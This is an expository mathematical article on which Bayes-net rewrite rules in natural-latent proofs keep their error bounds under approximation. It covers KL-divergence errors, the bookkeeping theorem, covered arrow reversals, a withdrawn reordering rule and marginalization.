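# Which Bayes-net rewrite rules in natural-latent proofs survive approximation

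## Diagrams as claims about a distribution, and what their error measures

A Bayes net is a directed acyclic graph in which each node stands for a random variable and the arrows between nodes never form a loop. Statisticians usually draw one to build a probability distribution. They choose the arrows, specify the probabilities of each variable given its parents (the variables that point into it), and multiply these together to get a joint distribution over all the variables.

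Research on natural latents uses the same graphs for a different purpose. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who developed much of this mathematics, want to know when two agents with different internal concepts can translate between them. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things but explain those predictions with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) answer in *Natural Latents* that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. They have in mind translation between humans and AI systems, and between old scientific theories and the new ones that replace them.

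Each step in a natural-latent proof applies a rewrite rule to one or more diagrams that a distribution satisfies and derives another diagram that it also satisfies. Real distributions satisfy such diagrams only approximately, so a proof is useful in practice only if small errors at the start guarantee a small error at the end. Whether they do depends on which rewrite rules the proof uses.

### The distribution comes first

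Take a die of unknown bias and roll it 1,000 times. Let X1 be the first 500 rolls, X2 the second 500, and Λ the bias. Whoever models this already has a joint distribution P over the three, which consists of a prior over biases and the usual probabilities for rolls. The diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 then stands for an equation that P may or may not satisfy:

P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) · P(X1|Λ) · P(X2|Λ)

Here P satisfies the equation, because the rolls are independent given the bias. If the thrower had a habit that favoured certain faces in both batches, the batches would stay correlated even given the bias, and the equation would be false. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes the diagrams as a way to "concisely state properties of the distribution".

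A diagram constrains a distribution only through its missing arrows. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables holds for any distribution, because it only restates the chain rule of probability. An arrow doesn't imply that the two variables it connects are dependent, so a distribution whose variables are all mutually independent satisfies every diagram over them. Unlike in causal inference, the arrows also carry no causal meaning, and a diagram in which a later event points to an earlier one can be perfectly true of P.

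### From KL divergence to one term per variable

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all joint outcomes y. The divergence is measured in bits, and is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. One can think of it as the bits wasted by using a code designed for Q to record outcomes from P. For example, a code designed for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time wastes about 0.03 bits per toss when used to record a fair coin.

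Wentworth and Lorell measure a diagram's error as the divergence of P from the product of P's own conditionals, each variable given its parents in the diagram. In the die example, that product is the right-hand side of the equation above. They prove, under the name factorization transfer, that this product is the closest to P of all distributions that factorize along the diagram. So the error is the divergence of P from the nearest distribution for which the diagram is exactly true.

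The second quantity to define is conditional mutual information:

I(A;B|C) = Σ P(a,b,c) log₂ [P(a|b,c) / P(a|c)]

This is the number of bits that A and B share once C is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. It also obeys a chain rule of its own, which does most of the work in the theory:

I(A; B,C | D) = I(A;B|D) + I(A;C|B,D)

In words, what B and C together reveal about A is what B reveals, plus what C adds for someone who already knows B.

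These two definitions fit together. List the variables of a diagram as Y1, …, Yn, in any order in which no arrow points backwards. For every distribution, the chain rule of probability gives P(Y1, …, Yn) as a product of terms P(Yi | all earlier variables). The product that belongs to the diagram has the terms P(Yi | parents of Yi) instead, and the parents are always among the earlier variables. Divide the first product by the second, take logarithms and average over P. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

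error = Σᵢ E[ log₂ P(Yi | all earlier) / P(Yi | parents) ]

Each term in this sum is a conditional mutual information, by the definition just given, with the parents in the place of C and the remaining earlier variables in the place of B. Hence:

error = Σᵢ I(Yi ; earlier non-parents | parents)

The variables in the die's diagram can be ordered Λ, X1, X2. Λ contributes zero because nothing comes before it, and X1 contributes zero because only its parent does. X2 has one earlier non-parent, X1, so the whole error is I(X2;X1|Λ). If the order is Λ, X2, X1, then X1 contributes that same amount and X2 contributes zero. The order can change each variable's share but not the total, because the divergence on the left is defined without an order.

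No term in the sum is negative, so if a diagram's error is 0.01 bits, the violation at any one variable is at most 0.01 bits. Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, calls the list of independences in this sum the recursive basis of the network. Kenig also proves that any other independence that follows from the diagram by d-separation, the standard graphical test, holds to within the diagram's error.

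### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable added to a model of observed variables. The distribution of the observed variables stays fixed, so choosing a latent means choosing its probabilities given those variables. A natural latent is a latent Λ that meets the following two conditions.

Mediation requires that X1 and X2 be independent given Λ. The diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 represents this condition, and its error is I(X1;X2|Λ). In the die example this error is zero, because the two batches of rolls are independent given the bias.

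Redundancy requires, roughly, that one can learn Λ from either observable alone. The stochastic form, one of two, requires only that leaving out either observable loses no information about Λ. Its diagrams are X1 → X2 → Λ and X2 → X1 → Λ, and by the decomposition their errors are I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1). For the die, I(Λ;X1|X2) is how much information the first 500 rolls add about the bias once the other 500 are known.

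Wentworth and Lorell say only that both batches yield approximately the same estimate of the bias, but a standard large-sample calculation puts each redundancy error at roughly 2.5 bits. A six-sided die has five free parameters, and going from 500 rolls to 1,000 shrinks the uncertainty about each by a factor of about √2, or half a bit. Longer batches do not reduce the error, because doubling the data always adds about the same amount of information about the bias. The information that the two batches share, however, grows by another 2.5 bits each time both double in length. The bias is therefore a good natural latent when the error is measured relative to the shared information, but a less impressive one when it is measured in absolute bits.

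The deterministic form of redundancy is stronger, requiring that X1 alone determine Λ and that X2 alone do so too. The errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), where H(A|B) is the average number of bits needed to specify A after learning B. To express this as a diagram, Wentworth and Lorell draw two copies of the same variable, Λ ← X1 → Λ. The diagram requires Λ to be independent of itself given X1, which is possible only if X1 determines Λ. The decomposition confirms this, since its only nonzero term is I(Λ;Λ|X1), which equals H(Λ|X1).

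The deterministic form implies the stochastic one, with no loss in the bound:

I(Λ;X1|X2) = H(Λ|X2) − H(Λ|X1,X2) ≤ H(Λ|X2)

The converse fails, as the die example shows. No finite number of rolls determines the later decimal places of the bias, so H(Λ|X1) is very large if Λ is the bias to many digits (and infinite if Λ is an exact real number). Rounding the bias coarsely lowers this entropy but raises the mediation error, because the rounded value no longer captures everything the two batches share.

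Wentworth and Lorell work out an extreme case of such rounding with a coin. Carol, who considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely, flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all of which comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. So the median is very nearly redundant in the deterministic sense. But it is a poor mediator, because knowing that most of the first batch were heads barely helps Carol predict whether the second will have 550 heads or 950, while seeing the whole first batch helps a great deal.

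*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states all of these conditions without diagrams, directly as bounds on mutual information and entropy.

### What it takes to survive approximation

A rewrite rule survives approximation if there is a constant λ such that, for every distribution over a given number of variables, the derived diagram's error is at most λ times the sum of the starting diagrams' errors. The constant may grow with the number of variables, but it must not depend on the distribution or on how many values each variable can take.

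Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, studied this requirement for conditional independences, with databases in mind, and they call such an inequality an approximate implication. An exact implication is weaker. It guarantees only that if all the starting errors are zero, the derived error is zero too. Every approximate implication yields the exact one at once: put zero on the right-hand side, and the left-hand side, which cannot be negative, must be zero as well. What one would like is the reverse, and often it holds. Suppose A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B. Then A is independent of C, and the chain rule delivers the bound along with the conclusion:

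I(A;C) ≤ I(A; B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

So λ = 1 will do. It is tempting to suppose that every valid rule behaves like this, perhaps with a larger constant.

Kenig and Suciu show otherwise with four binary variables. Their rule is that C and D are independent if four premises hold: C and D are independent given A, C and D are independent given B, A and B are independent, and B and C are independent given D. The rule is valid at zero error. Now let (A,B,C,D) take the values 0000 and 0101 with probability ½ − ε each, and 1010 and 1100 with probability ε each. This distribution comes from *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012).

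Three of the premises hold exactly. C and D are independent given A, because one of them is constant once A is known, and they are independent given B for the same reason. A and B are also independent. The fourth premise, that B and C are independent given D, fails slightly. When D = 0, the events B = 1 and C = 1 each have probability about 2ε and never occur together, whereas independent events would coincide with probability about 4ε². The resulting error, I(B;C|D), is about 2.9ε² bits. The conclusion, that C and D are independent, fails by far more. C = 1 occurs with probability ε and reveals that D = 0, which provides about one bit of information, so I(C;D) is about ε bits.

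| ε | Sum of input errors (bits) | Output error (bits) | Output divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.0098 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 | 0.0010 | 346 |

Whatever constant one proposes, a small enough ε defeats it.

The output error still goes to zero here, but much more slowly than the input error, roughly as its square root. Kenig and Suciu illustrate this with two-by-two positive semidefinite matrices, which can be read as tables of variances and covariances. A quantity with zero variance has zero covariance with everything, but a quantity with a variance of 0.0001 can have a covariance of 0.01 with a quantity of variance 1.

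A square root may be acceptable for a single step, but proofs about natural latents chain several steps together. Three square roots in a row turn an error of a millionth of a bit into about 0.18 bits, while three steps with λ = 2 turn it into eight millionths of a bit. Other steps do worse than a square root, including the intersection property, an inference that is valid for distributions without zero probabilities. Kenig proves that no constant λ exists for it, even for those distributions.

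A large class of rules is safe, because a finite λ exists whenever an exact implication follows from Shannon's basic inequalities alone (in effect, from the chain rule and the fact that entropies and conditional mutual informations are never negative). Kenig and Suciu's general bound on λ for n variables is (2ⁿ)!, which is about 21 trillion for four variables, so a usable error guarantee requires working out the constant for each rule.

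## Rewriting one diagram: re-rooting, adding arrows and reversing arrows

When a rewrite starts from a single diagram, keeps the same variables and is valid at zero error, the constant is always 1, meaning the new diagram's error is at most the old one's for any distribution. Wentworth and Lorell did not yet have this general result when they posted *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* in November 2023. They proved some single-diagram rules individually and listed others, mostly without proof, as minor "bookkeeping" rules, one of which was false.

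### Moving the root

A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of a widget on an assembly line, where X1, X2, X3 and X4 are the widget's states after each of four steps. A hole drilled in the wrong place at one step can make a part fit badly at the next. If only the widget's current state matters for what follows, the distribution satisfies X1 → X2 → X3 → X4. X1 is the root of this diagram, meaning the variable without parents.

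The same distribution also satisfies X1 ← X2 ← X3 → X4, whose root is X3. The factory still performs its steps in order, but a simulation could draw the state after step 3 first, use it to draw the states after steps 2 and 4, and then draw the state after step 1 from the state after step 2. The simulated widgets would have the right distribution.

To see why, write out the product for the chain rooted at X1:

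P(X1) · P(X2|X1) · P(X3|X2) · P(X4|X3)

The first two factors multiply to P(X1, X2), which also equals P(X2) · P(X1|X2). Put that in their place:

P(X1|X2) · P(X2) · P(X3|X2) · P(X4|X3)

This is the product for X1 ← X2 → X3 → X4. The same substitution in P(X2) · P(X3|X2) moves the root to X3, and repeating it can move the root to any variable in the chain. The products are equal for every P, whether or not P satisfies the chain, so P diverges from each of them by the same amount and re-rooting does not change the error.

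Each variable's share of the error does change. With the root at X1, the error is I(X3;X1|X2) + I(X4;X1,X2|X3), and comes from X3 and X4. With the root at X4, it is I(X2;X4|X3) + I(X1;X3,X4|X2), and comes from X2 and X1. The chain rule expands both sums into the same three terms:

I(X1;X3|X2) + I(X2;X4|X3) + I(X1;X4|X2,X3)

Anyone who tracks errors variable by variable therefore has to recompute the shares after re-rooting.

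The post leaves trees as an exercise. In a tree, one variable is the root and every other variable has exactly one parent. Suppose the root R has a child S. Reversing the arrow between them replaces P(R) · P(S|R) with the equal product P(S) · P(R|S). Now S has no parent, R's only parent is S, and all other variables keep the parent they had, so the diagram is still a tree with S as its root. Repeating this step along the path from the root to any other variable makes that variable the root.

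One can also see this from a formula for the error of a tree in which the arrows' directions do not appear:

error = [ Σᵢ H(Yi) − H(Y1, …, Yn) ] − Σ over links I(Yi;Yj)

H(Y) is the unconditional entropy of Y. The bracketed term measures how far the variables are from being mutually independent, and depends only on P. The last sum is the dependence that the tree's links account for.

The diagrams for natural latents are small trees, so this rule applies to them. Mediation can be drawn as X1 ← Λ → X2 or as X1 → Λ → X2, with error I(X1;X2|Λ) in both cases. The stochastic redundancy diagram X1 → X2 → Λ can become X1 ← X2 → Λ, which has the same shape as mediation, with X2 in the middle.

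### Borrowing a diagram from a nearby distribution

The general result for single diagrams depends on factorization transfer, which the previous section introduced without proof. If a distribution Q satisfies a diagram exactly and the divergence D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the diagram to within ε.

For the proof, write P_G for the product of P's own conditionals along the diagram G. Multiply and divide by P_G inside the logarithm:

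D(P‖Q) = E[ log₂ P/P_G ] + E[ log₂ P_G/Q ]

The first term is the diagram's error. In the second term, both P_G and Q are products with one factor per variable, so the logarithm becomes a sum:

E[ log₂ P_G/Q ] = Σᵢ E[ log₂ P(Yi | parents) / Q(Yi | parents) ]

Each term in this sum is the KL divergence between P's and Q's conditional distributions of Yi, averaged over the settings of the parents. No term can be negative, so dropping the sum gives error ≤ D(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

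An example shows what the dropped terms contain. Suppose Q models two tosses of a coin as fair and independent. Under the true distribution P, each toss lands heads 60% of the time and the tosses are slightly correlated: two heads have probability 0.38, two tails 0.18, and each mixed result 0.22. The divergence D(P‖Q) is 0.063 bits, but the diagram for independence, two variables with no arrow, has an error of only 0.005 bits. The remaining 0.058 bits come from Q having the wrong bias, which has no bearing on whether the tosses are independent.

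### The bookkeeping theorem

In October 2024 Wentworth added a theorem to *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* that replaced the list of bookkeeping rules. Suppose every distribution that factorizes along diagram 1 also factorizes along diagram 2. Then for every distribution P, whether or not it satisfies either diagram:

error of diagram 2 ≤ error of diagram 1

The proof uses factorization transfer with a well-chosen Q. Let Q be the product of P's own conditionals along diagram 1.

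1. By definition, D(P‖Q) is the error of diagram 1.
2. Q factorizes along diagram 1, because that is how it was built. By the assumption, Q also factorizes along diagram 2.
3. Factorization transfer, applied to diagram 2, gives an error of at most D(P‖Q).

If each diagram implies the other, the theorem applies in both directions and their errors are equal. Re-rooting is a case of this.

The theorem requires a single starting diagram because step 2 uses a Q that satisfies everything the rewrite assumes. With two starting diagrams, the product along one need not satisfy the other, and there may be no distribution near P that satisfies both. For example, any Q that exactly satisfies all the premises of Kenig and Suciu's four-variable rule also satisfies its conclusion, so by factorization transfer its distance from P is at least the conclusion's error. In the last row of the earlier table, the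 premises fail by three millionths of a bit, but the nearest such Q is at least about a thousandth of a bit away.

### Adding an arrow

Adding an arrow to a diagram, as long as it does not close a loop, can only lower the error. The bookkeeping theorem covers this, since a distribution that satisfies a diagram also satisfies it with an extra arrow. The decomposition from the previous section gives the exact amount. Suppose the new arrow runs from Yj to Yk, and list the variables in an order that suits the enlarged diagram. Before the change, Yj was one of the earlier non-parents of Yk. The chain rule separates its contribution from that of the others:

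I(Yk ; Yj, others | parents) = I(Yk ; Yj | parents) + I(Yk ; others | parents, Yj)

The new arrow makes Yj a parent of Yk, so only the last term stays in the error. The error falls by I(Yk;Yj|parents), and no other variable's term changes.

The same equation shows that deleting the arrow from Yj to Yk increases the error by I(Yk;Yj|remaining parents). This increase can be as large as the entropy of Yk, even if the diagram with the arrow holds exactly. A proof can therefore add arrows freely, but removing one requires a further fact about P.

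Adding an arrow loses information because the new diagram rules out fewer distributions. In the die example, adding an arrow from X1 to X2 in X1 ← Λ → X2 reduces the error to zero, but the resulting diagram holds for any three variables.

### Reading off an independence

The d-separation test, which finds the other independences that a diagram implies, works with trails. These are paths through the diagram that ignore the direction of the arrows. A variable on a trail is a collider if both of the trail's arrows at that point lead into it. A set C blocks a trail in either of two cases:

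- the trail passes through a variable in C that is not a collider;
- the trail passes through a collider that is not in C and from which no chain of forward arrows leads into C.

C d-separates A from B if it blocks every trail between them. A and B are then independent given C in every distribution that satisfies the diagram.

In the usual five-variable textbook example, the season influences both rain and whether a sprinkler runs, rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wet pavement is slippery. Given the season, rain and sprinkler are d-separated. Knowing the season blocks the trail through it, and the trail through the wet pavement is blocked because wetness is a collider and nothing is known about it. Learning that the pavement is slippery opens the second trail, so the absence of rain then suggests that the sprinkler ran.

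When the diagram holds only approximately, the bookkeeping theorem bounds any independence found this way. Construct a second diagram with the variables of C first, then those of A and B, then everything else. Draw all the arrows this order allows, except those between A and B. The only independence that this diagram requires is that of A and B given C, and its error is I(A;B|C). If C d-separates A from B in the original diagram, every distribution that satisfies the original satisfies the new one as well. Hence:

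I(A;B|C) ≤ error of the original diagram

So if the pavement diagram has an error of 0.01 bits, rain and sprinkler share at most 0.01 bits once the season is known.

This is Kenig's bound from the previous section. It first appeared in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (Kenig, 2021), which was motivated by a different problem. Algorithms that learn a diagram from data find independences that hold only approximately, and people then read further independences off the diagram as if it were exact.

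Kenig's proof also uses a different method, induction on the number of variables. The last variable in the order appears in only one of the independences that define the diagram. If the independence to be proved does not involve that variable, it follows from the rest of the diagram. If it does, the chain rule splits off a part that the last variable's own term bounds. The argument uses only Shannon's basic inequalities, so it applies to any quantities that obey them. The bookkeeping proof is much shorter but requires constructing a probability distribution.

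The factor of 1 cannot be improved, because Kenig gives a family of cases in which the bound is an equality. In the diagrams for these cases, X1 has no arrows, and arrows connect all the other variables to one another. The diagram's error is then I(X1; X2, …, Xn), which is also the mutual information for the independence read off the diagram.

The bound applies to each independence separately, and the violations can add up to more than the diagram's error. Suppose X1 shares 0.01 bits of information with X2, and X3 is a copy of X2. The diagram X2 → X3, with X1 unconnected, has an error of 0.01 bits. But X1 also shares 0.01 bits with X3, so the two violations add up to 0.02 bits. Breaking a diagram into separate independences and assembling a new diagram from them can therefore give a looser error bound than necessary, while going from one diagram to the other in a single step adds no error.

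### The rule that Wentworth and Lorell withdrew

A set of variables forms a complete subgraph if an arrow connects every pair of them. The original list of bookkeeping rules in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* allowed any reordering of the variables in a complete subgraph, with no increase in error, as long as it created no loop. The rule is appealing because a complete subgraph does not restrict how its own variables relate to each other, and the chain rule of probability works in any order.

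The mistake was discovered after a reader, Oli, tried to simplify the post's main proof. Oli's version seemed to reach the same conclusion from strictly weaker assumptions. Wentworth gave a counterexample to this stronger result and traced the problem to a reordering step that the published rule allowed. The post now marks the rule as wrong and acknowledges Oli's help in finding the error.

Three variables are enough to show the failure. Let A and C be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let B be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This distribution satisfies A → B ← C exactly. A and B form a complete subgraph because an arrow joins them. Reversing that arrow reorders them and gives the diagram C → B → A. This diagram has no loop, so the withdrawn rule would guarantee an error of zero.

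The product for C → B → A is P(C) · P(B|C) · P(A|B). B is independent of C, and A is independent of B, so each factor is ½ and the product is ⅛ for every outcome.

| Outcomes | True probability of each | Product for A → B ← C | Product for C → B → A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four in which B is the XOR of A and C | ¼ | ¼ | ⅛ |
| The other four | 0 | 0 | ⅛ |

For every outcome that can occur, the true probability is twice the product for C → B → A, so the error is log₂ 2, or one bit. The reordered diagram requires A and C to be independent given B, but someone who knows B can work out A from C.

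Replacing each coin with a string of k fair coins and taking the XOR position by position raises the rewritten diagram's error from one bit to k bits, while the original diagram's error stays at zero. Because the original error is zero, no bound that multiplies it by a constant or uses its square root can hold. The rule is invalid even for exact diagrams, unlike Kenig and Suciu's four-variable rule, which fails only under approximation.

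### When a reversal is free

The reordering rule does hold if no arrow enters the subgraph from outside. The subgraph's factors then multiply to the joint distribution of its variables, which can be factorized in any order, and the arrows that leave the subgraph stay as they are. According to the post, its main proof needs only this case. If every variable in the subgraph has the same outside parents Z, the same argument works with the joint distribution given Z.

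Wentworth wrote in the correction that he had not worked out the most general version, but it follows from a theorem that Verma and Pearl proved in 1990. Chickering (2013), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, builds on it. Two diagrams are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same distributions satisfy both, if and only if they meet two conditions:

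- they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction;
- they have the same colliders with unlinked parents.

Reordering a complete subgraph changes no links, so the first condition always holds. The reordering is therefore free exactly when it creates no loop and neither creates nor destroys a collider whose parents are unlinked. The XOR example has such a collider at B in A → B ← C, since no arrow links A and C, and reversing A → B destroys it.

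The restriction to unlinked parents is essential. When three variables have arrows between every pair, one of them is always a collider, and the order determines which one. But all six orders are equivalent, because none of them restricts the distribution.

For a single arrow the test is simpler. Chickering defines an arrow X → Y as covered if X and Y have the same parents apart from X itself. Call the shared parents Z. Reversing a covered arrow leaves the product unchanged, for the same reason that re-rooting does:

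P(X|Z) · P(Y|X,Z) = P(X,Y|Z) = P(Y|Z) · P(X|Y,Z)

Reversing an arrow X → Y that is not covered always creates a loop, destroys a collider or creates a new one. Chickering proves this by cases. Suppose Y has a parent W that X lacks. If X and W are unlinked, the reversal destroys a collider at Y. If X points to W, the reversal creates the loop Y → X → W → Y. Now suppose X has a parent W that Y lacks. Then W and Y must be unlinked, because an arrow from Y to W would already have made a loop, so the reversal creates a new collider at X.

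Chickering also proves that one can turn any diagram into any equivalent one by reversing covered arrows one at a time, without reversing any arrow twice. To find the next arrow, Chickering lists the variables in an order in which no arrow points backwards, and takes the first variable with an incoming arrow that still has to change direction. Of all such arrows into that variable, the one whose starting point comes latest in the list is always covered, so it is reversed next.

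If an arrow X → Y is not covered, one can cover it by adding arrows to X from all of Y's other parents and to Y from all of X's parents, and then reverse it. This never raises the error, because adding arrows never raises it and reversing a covered arrow leaves it unchanged. The method works whenever X → Y is the only directed path from X to Y. In that case, the variables can be ordered so that every arrow points forwards and X comes immediately before Y. The added arrows also point forwards in this order, so neither they nor the reversal creates a cycle. If there is another directed path from X to Y, reversing the arrow would create a cycle, whatever arrows one added.

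In the XOR example, the repair adds C → A and then reverses A → B. In the resulting diagram, C points to both A and B, and B points to A. This diagram has zero error because it holds for any three variables, but it no longer records that the coins are independent. The withdrawn rule reversed the arrow without weakening the diagram in this way.

### Two moves are enough

If every distribution that satisfies diagram 1 also satisfies diagram 2, some sequence of covered reversals and added arrows turns diagram 1 into diagram 2. *Complexity analysis of Bayesian learning of high-dimensional DAG models* (2021) gives the theorem in this form, and *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) restates it. No diagram in the sequence has a directed cycle, and each one still implies diagram 2.

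This gives a second, more precise proof of the bookkeeping theorem. Covered reversals don't change the error, and each added arrow lowers it by a known conditional mutual information. The difference between the errors of diagram 1 and diagram 2 is therefore the sum of these conditional mutual informations over the added arrows. Like Kenig's proof, this argument uses only Shannon's inequalities.

One can check whether a proposed rewrite is valid without finding the sequence. The test takes the variables in an order in which no arrow of diagram 2 points backwards, and checks that each variable's parents in diagram 2 d-separate it from all other earlier variables in diagram 1. If every check succeeds, the rewrite is valid with a factor of 1. If one fails, some distribution satisfies diagram 1 but not diagram 2. The withdrawn rule fails this test because B is the only parent of A in C → B → A,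 but conditioning on B in A → B ← C connects A and C.

The appendix to Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper includes the bookkeeping theorem and factorization transfer, with proofs, but no longer includes the reordering rule.

In a review of the original post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether one could classify all rules by which Bayes nets imply other Bayes nets. These two moves are a complete classification for one starting diagram and a fixed set of variables. The problem is much harder with several starting diagrams, because any single conditional independence can be drawn as a diagram, using the d-separation construction above. A complete classification would therefore have to cover all implications between conditional independences. Studený proved, as Kenig recounts, that no finite set of axioms can generate all these implications.

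## Marginalization: removing, adding and regrouping variables

The bookkeeping theorem applies to diagrams over the same variables, but proofs about natural latents also introduce a latent, drop one that is no longer needed, or group 500 rolls of a die into a single variable. None of these changes increases the error, as long as the new diagram would hold if the old one held exactly. Fixing a variable at one value can multiply the error by any factor, even though it looks much like removing the variable.

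### Deleting a variable

A diagram over only some of the variables describes their marginal distribution, which is P with the other variables summed out. A variable without children is the easiest to sum out. It can come last in the order, so it appears in no other variable's term, and deleting it removes its own term from the error. In the pavement example, nothing depends on whether the pavement is slippery, so deleting that variable leaves the other four with the same arrows and an error that is no larger.

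Repeating this step can reduce a diagram to any set of variables that includes all of its members' ancestors. In the exact case, the remaining arrows completely describe the marginal distributions over such a set, which Evans (2014) gives as a well-known special case in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*.

Wentworth and Lorell do not list a rule for deleting a variable that has children, but one follows from factorization transfer. Let P be a distribution that satisfies a diagram G over variables Y and Z with error ε, and let H be a diagram over Y alone. Suppose that whenever a distribution satisfies G exactly, its marginal over Y satisfies H. Let Q be the product of P's conditionals along G, so that D(P‖Q) = ε.

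1. KL divergence has a chain rule: D(P(Y,Z)‖Q(Y,Z)) = D(P(Y)‖Q(Y)) + E[ D(P(Z|Y)‖Q(Z|Y)) ]. The last term cannot be negative, so D(P(Y)‖Q(Y)) ≤ ε.
2. Q satisfies G, so its marginal satisfies H. By factorization transfer, H's error is at most D(P(Y)‖Q(Y)), and therefore at most ε.

So marginalization survives approximation with a constant of 1. The first step also shows why the error can be smaller after summing out a latent than it is for the full diagram.

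### What the new diagram must contain

Take the chain A → L → B → C and delete L. Simply erasing L and its arrows would leave A unconnected to B → C, which wrongly requires A to be independent of B. L's parent has to point to L's child instead, which gives A → B → C. The errors are:

- with L: I(A;B|L) + I(C;A,L|B)
- without L: I(A;C|B)

By the chain rule, the second is smaller by I(A;B|L) + I(C;L|A,B).

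If L has several children, they need arrows between them as well, because their dependence may have come from L. Suppose ability affects a student's scores in both mathematics and French, and practice in each subject affects the score in that subject. After deleting ability, we add an arrow from the mathematics score to the French score. The French score then also needs an arrow from mathematics practice, because among students with the same mathematics score, those who practised mathematics more probably have less ability and so tend to do worse in French.

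In general, we list L's children in an order in which no arrow points backwards. Each child keeps its other parents and gains arrows from L's parents, from L's earlier children, and from those children's other parents. The covered reversals of the previous section produce the same diagram. For each child in order, we add the arrows that cover the arrow from L, then reverse the arrow from L. Once L has no children left, we delete it. This is a second proof that the error does not grow, and it accounts for the whole reduction in error, because each added arrow removes one conditional mutual information and deleting L removes its remaining term.

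Removing a variable sometimes leaves a diagram that places no constraint on the remaining variables. Deleting Λ from X1 ← Λ → X2 requires an arrow between X1 and X2, and a diagram with that arrow holds for any two variables. Mediation on its own doesn't constrain the observed variables either, because a copy of X1 always mediates between X1 and X2. *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* (2015) notes that the same is true of larger models, such as hidden Markov models and the tree models used in evolutionary biology, when one treats the hidden part as a single unrestricted common parent.

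### Marginals that need two-headed arrows

The student example has a further complication. With ability deleted, two facts remain:

- French practice is independent of mathematics practice and the mathematics score.
- Mathematics practice is independent of French practice and the French score.

An arrow from the mathematics score to the French score preserves the first fact but loses the second, because the French score then needs an arrow from mathematics practice. An arrow in the other direction does the reverse. No ordinary diagram expresses both facts. A proof can keep both diagrams, each with an error of at most ε, but expressing both facts in a single graph requires a two-headed arrow between the scores, which stands for a hidden common parent.

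Two-headed arrows between pairs of variables are still not always enough. Evans shows that one can assume every hidden variable has exactly two children, as Pearl and Verma had claimed, only if one looks at conditional independences alone. For example, a single hidden parent can produce three copies of one coin flip, but three independent hidden variables, each a parent of a different pair, cannot. The first two copies are independent given the hidden variable they share, so they can always agree only if that variable determines them. By the same argument, the hidden variable shared by the first and third copies must determine the first. But these two hidden variables are independent, so the first copy would have to be a constant. Evans therefore uses hyperedges, which can join any number of variables. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025)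 adopts the same graphs for this reason.

Some constraints are not independences at all. Take the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 and add a hidden variable U that points to X2 and X4. Without U, the only conditional independence left is that of X1 and X3 given X2. But, as Evans recounts, the following sum must also be the same for every value of x1:

Σ P(x2|x1) · P(x4|x1,x2,x3), summed over x2

This is a Verma constraint. An ordinary diagram cannot express it, so a proof that deletes U and continues with ordinary diagrams loses it. The first step of the marginalization proof still shows that the marginal of P is within ε bits of a distribution that satisfies the Verma constraint exactly.

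### Introducing a variable

Oli, the reader who helped find the mistake in the reordering rule, proposed two further bookkeeping moves in the discussion of *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, partly to avoid using the post's stitching rule. One adds a new variable with an arrow from every variable already in the diagram. The error stays the same because the new variable comes last and has no earlier non-parents. Choosing a latent is a move of this kind, since we define the latent by its conditional distribution given the observed variables.

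The arrows must point towards the new variable. In the XOR example, the diagram with only the coins A and C and no arrow between them has zero error, and adding B as their child keeps the error at zero. Adding B as their parent instead gives A ← B → C, which has an error of one bit.

Leaving out some of the arrows, so that the new variable N gets them only from a set S, raises the error by I(N; all other variables | S). Wentworth and Lorell use a case of this that they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. One can attach another copy of Y to any diagram that contains X, with X as its only parent, and the error rises by at most H(Y|X). The bound holds because, once X is known, Y cannot share more information with the other variables than the uncertainty that remains about Y, which is H(Y|X).

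Carol's coin example reaches this bound. In the diagram where the bias mediates between the batches, attaching the first batch's median to the second batch adds the full 0.058 bits to the error, because the first batch is also in the diagram and removes any uncertainty about the median that remains given the second batch.

### Expanding and merging

Oli's other move expands a node that stands for several variables. Replace the node with a complete subgraph of its members, and give every member all the arrows that entered or left the original node. This leaves the error unchanged. If the node stands for Y1 and Y2, its term splits by the chain rule:

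I(Y1,Y2 ; others | parents) = I(Y1 ; others | parents) + I(Y2 ; others | parents, Y1)

The right-hand side is the sum of the two members' terms in the expanded diagram. The other variables' terms don't change, because any variable that had the node as a parent now has both members as parents.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* also allows the reverse step, merging two nodes into one that inherits all their arrows, provided this creates no loop. In A → M → B, for instance, A and B cannot merge, because the combined node would be both a parent and a child of M. An allowed merge amounts to adding arrows until the two nodes look like an expanded pair, then undoing the expansion. The error falls by the amount the added arrows remove. In the assembly-line chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, merging X2 and X3 reduces the error from three terms to one, I(X1;X4|X2,X3).

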